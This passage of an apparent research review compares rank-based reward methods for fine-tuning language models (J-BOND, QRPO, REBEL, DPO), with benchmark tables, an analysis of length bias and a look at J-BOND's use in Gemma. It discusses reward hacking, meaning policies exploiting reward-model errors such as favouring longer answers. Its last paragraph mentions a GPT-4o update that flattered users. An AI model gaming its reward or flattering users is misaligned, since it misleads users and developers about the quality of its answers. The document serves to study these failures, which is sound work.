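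The experiment does not isolate the effect of ranking, even on training scores, because J-BOND and REINFORCE differ in other ways. Half of J-BOND's loss trains the policy to imitate the better of two reference samples, and REINFORCE has no such term. J-BOND also measures rank against a moving anchor policy, while REINFORCE penalizes distance from the fixed base policy.

These components affect the results even when the rank-based reward stays the same. In one run, Sessa and colleagues replaced the anchor every 50 steps instead of shifting its weights a little after each step. The reward rose at the same rate, but the KL divergence was significantly higher. In another set of runs on the 2-billion-parameter model, a stronger penalty on distance from the anchor improved the trade-off. Some of J-BOND's lead over REINFORCE may also come from these components.

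Sessa and colleagues write that n is difficult to choose because too large a value will eventually cause overoptimization. Each further round of J-BOND raises the effective n, so training for too many rounds carries the same risk.

### QRPO and an outside benchmark

Matrenok and colleagues evaluated their chat models on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a large language model compares each answer with a fixed reference answer. The judge was not used in training. The reward model ArmoRM supplied the training signal for all the methods and also ranked the pairs used to train the DPO model.

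REBEL is the closest thing to a raw-score control. Like QRPO, it fits log-ratios by squared error, but it keeps the raw reward differences. The table gives the average ArmoRM score and the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate. It includes DPO because DPO uses only the order of each pair.

| Starting model and dataset | ArmoRM: REBEL | ArmoRM: DPO | ArmoRM: QRPO | AlpacaEval: REBEL | AlpacaEval: DPO | AlpacaEval: QRPO |
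|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 0.194 | 0.194 | 0.197 | 46.3% | 47.7% | 50.6% |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.150 | 39.5% | 39.4% | 49.8% |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 0.186 | 0.190 | 0.189 | 40.7% | 42.1% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 0.146 | 0.148 | 0.147 | 31.5% | 38.8% | 38.8% |

QRPO beat REBEL on the outside benchmark in all four settings, by 4 to 10 points. DPO beat REBEL by a small margin in two settings and by 7 points in a third, and matched it in the fourth. Keeping the size of the reward differences gave no measurable advantage on this benchmark.

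This is the most encouraging result for rank-based rewards, but it doesn't match the pattern we would expect if they had reduced hacking. If REBEL had exploited ArmoRM's errors more than QRPO did, it would have scored higher than QRPO on ArmoRM and lower on AlpacaEval, but it scored lower on both. A simpler explanation is that REBEL optimized less effectively in these experiments, perhaps because its loss constrains only the difference between two responses, while QRPO gives each response its own target.

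Each method's entry in the results table is also the best of many runs, chosen on a validation set. The chosen runs could differ in β, learning rate, and whether they trained on the dataset's answers or the starting model's own. The table does not report each policy's KL divergence from its base policy, so readers cannot compare the methods at equal KL.

QRPO also did best on LeetCode, where the evaluation used the same measure as the training reward but on different problems. Apart from gaps in the test suites, reward and quality are almost the same in such a task, so a policy had little to hack. The experiment shows that a quantile reward can work for code, but it provides little evidence on whether such a reward protects against a flawed reward model.

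### Length bias

Reward models and human raters often give longer answers higher scores even when the answers are no better, so policies trained on these scores become verbose. Matrenok and colleagues examined this form of reward hacking in the best Llama model that each method produced on Magpie-Air.

They measured the length of each of the trained model's answers to test prompts relative to the reference responses to the same prompt, then compared this length with the implicit reward, β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)). Up to a constant for each prompt, this is the reward for which the trained policy would be optimal. If the implicit reward increases with length, training has favoured longer answers.

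DPO showed the upward slope that earlier researchers had found. So did SimPO, a variant that divides an answer's log-probability by its length to counter the bias, although its answers were shorter overall. QRPO and REBEL showed almost no trend.

REBEL trains on raw reward differences, so the quantile transform cannot be what removed the trend, and Matrenok and colleagues do not claim that it was. They argue that ArmoRM's developers trained it to counteract length bias, and that QRPO and REBEL use its numerical scores. In their account, DPO and SimPO bring the bias back by reducing those scores to a choice between two answers.

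QRPO's own setup on Magpie-Air casts doubt on this account. QRPO estimated each quantile from a single reference sample, so every training answer had a reward of either 0 or 1. The length trend was absent even though these rewards contain only one bit per answer, no more than a preference label.

The form of the loss may explain the pattern better. When one reward model labels every pair, the labels never contradict each other, so DPO can always lower its loss by widening the gap between the two answers' log-ratios. QRPO and REBEL instead train towards fixed numerical targets, and a response that has reached its target gets no further push. Features that differ slightly between preferred and rejected answers, such as length, therefore have less room to grow. Nobody has tested this explanation here, but one could do so by giving DPO softer labels that match the size of the score difference.

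AlpacaEval's results are also mixed. The benchmark reports win rates with and without a length correction, which usually lowers the win rate of models that give long answers. For QRPO's Llama model on UltraFeedback, the correction lowered the win rate from 65.6% to 49.8%, while REBEL's two figures in that setting differed by less than 2 points. For the Mistral models, REBEL lost 4 to 6 points to the correction, while QRPO lost 2 or gained 2. Judging from these gaps, QRPO's answers were longer than REBEL's in some settings but not in others.

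The analysis would in any case be a weak test of rank-based rewards, because the reward model had little length bias to exploit. Testing whether ranking helps would require training on a reward model that overvalues length. If longer answers rank higher under that model, they still get higher rewards after the quantile transform, so ranking could help only where a few very long answers score far above the rest.

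In Matrenok and colleagues' preliminary runs, the log-quantile gave slightly worse results than the linear quantile. Sessa and colleagues had based their conjecture partly on the logarithm's strong penalty for bad responses, and this result is weak evidence that the penalty does not produce better policies in every training method.

The comparison is not strong evidence, since it was reported without figures and concerned overall performance. The small number of reference samples may also have affected the result, because it often makes the estimated quantile zero, and the log reward then depends on the value chosen to replace minus infinity.

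### Use in the Gemma models

Google DeepMind has used J-BOND, which has a rank-based reward, outside research experiments. Sessa and colleagues report that the company used it to fine-tune Gemma 1.1 (2B and 7B parameters), RecurrentGemma (2B and 9B) and CodeGemma 1.1. They describe the results as competitive and note that Gemma 1.1 7B did better than Mistral 7B v0.2 Instruct on safety and instruction following.

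These releases show that J-BOND works at the scale of real open models and produces models that a large company is willing to publish, but they do not show that ranking reduced reward hacking. Gemma and Mistral differ in their pretraining data, example answers and reward models, and any of these could explain the difference in quality. A better test would compare Gemma with a version trained on the raw scores of the same reward model, but the paper includes no human or independent evaluation of such a version.

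Developers also decide when to stop J-BOND training, so they can pick a version from before quality begins to suffer. A policy trained on raw scores would also avoid the worst hacking if stopped early enough. The released version therefore depends on both the reward and the developers' judgement about when to stop.

A released model may still be prone to reward hacking. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in 2025, but it had already reached users by the time the company acknowledged how strongly it flattered them.
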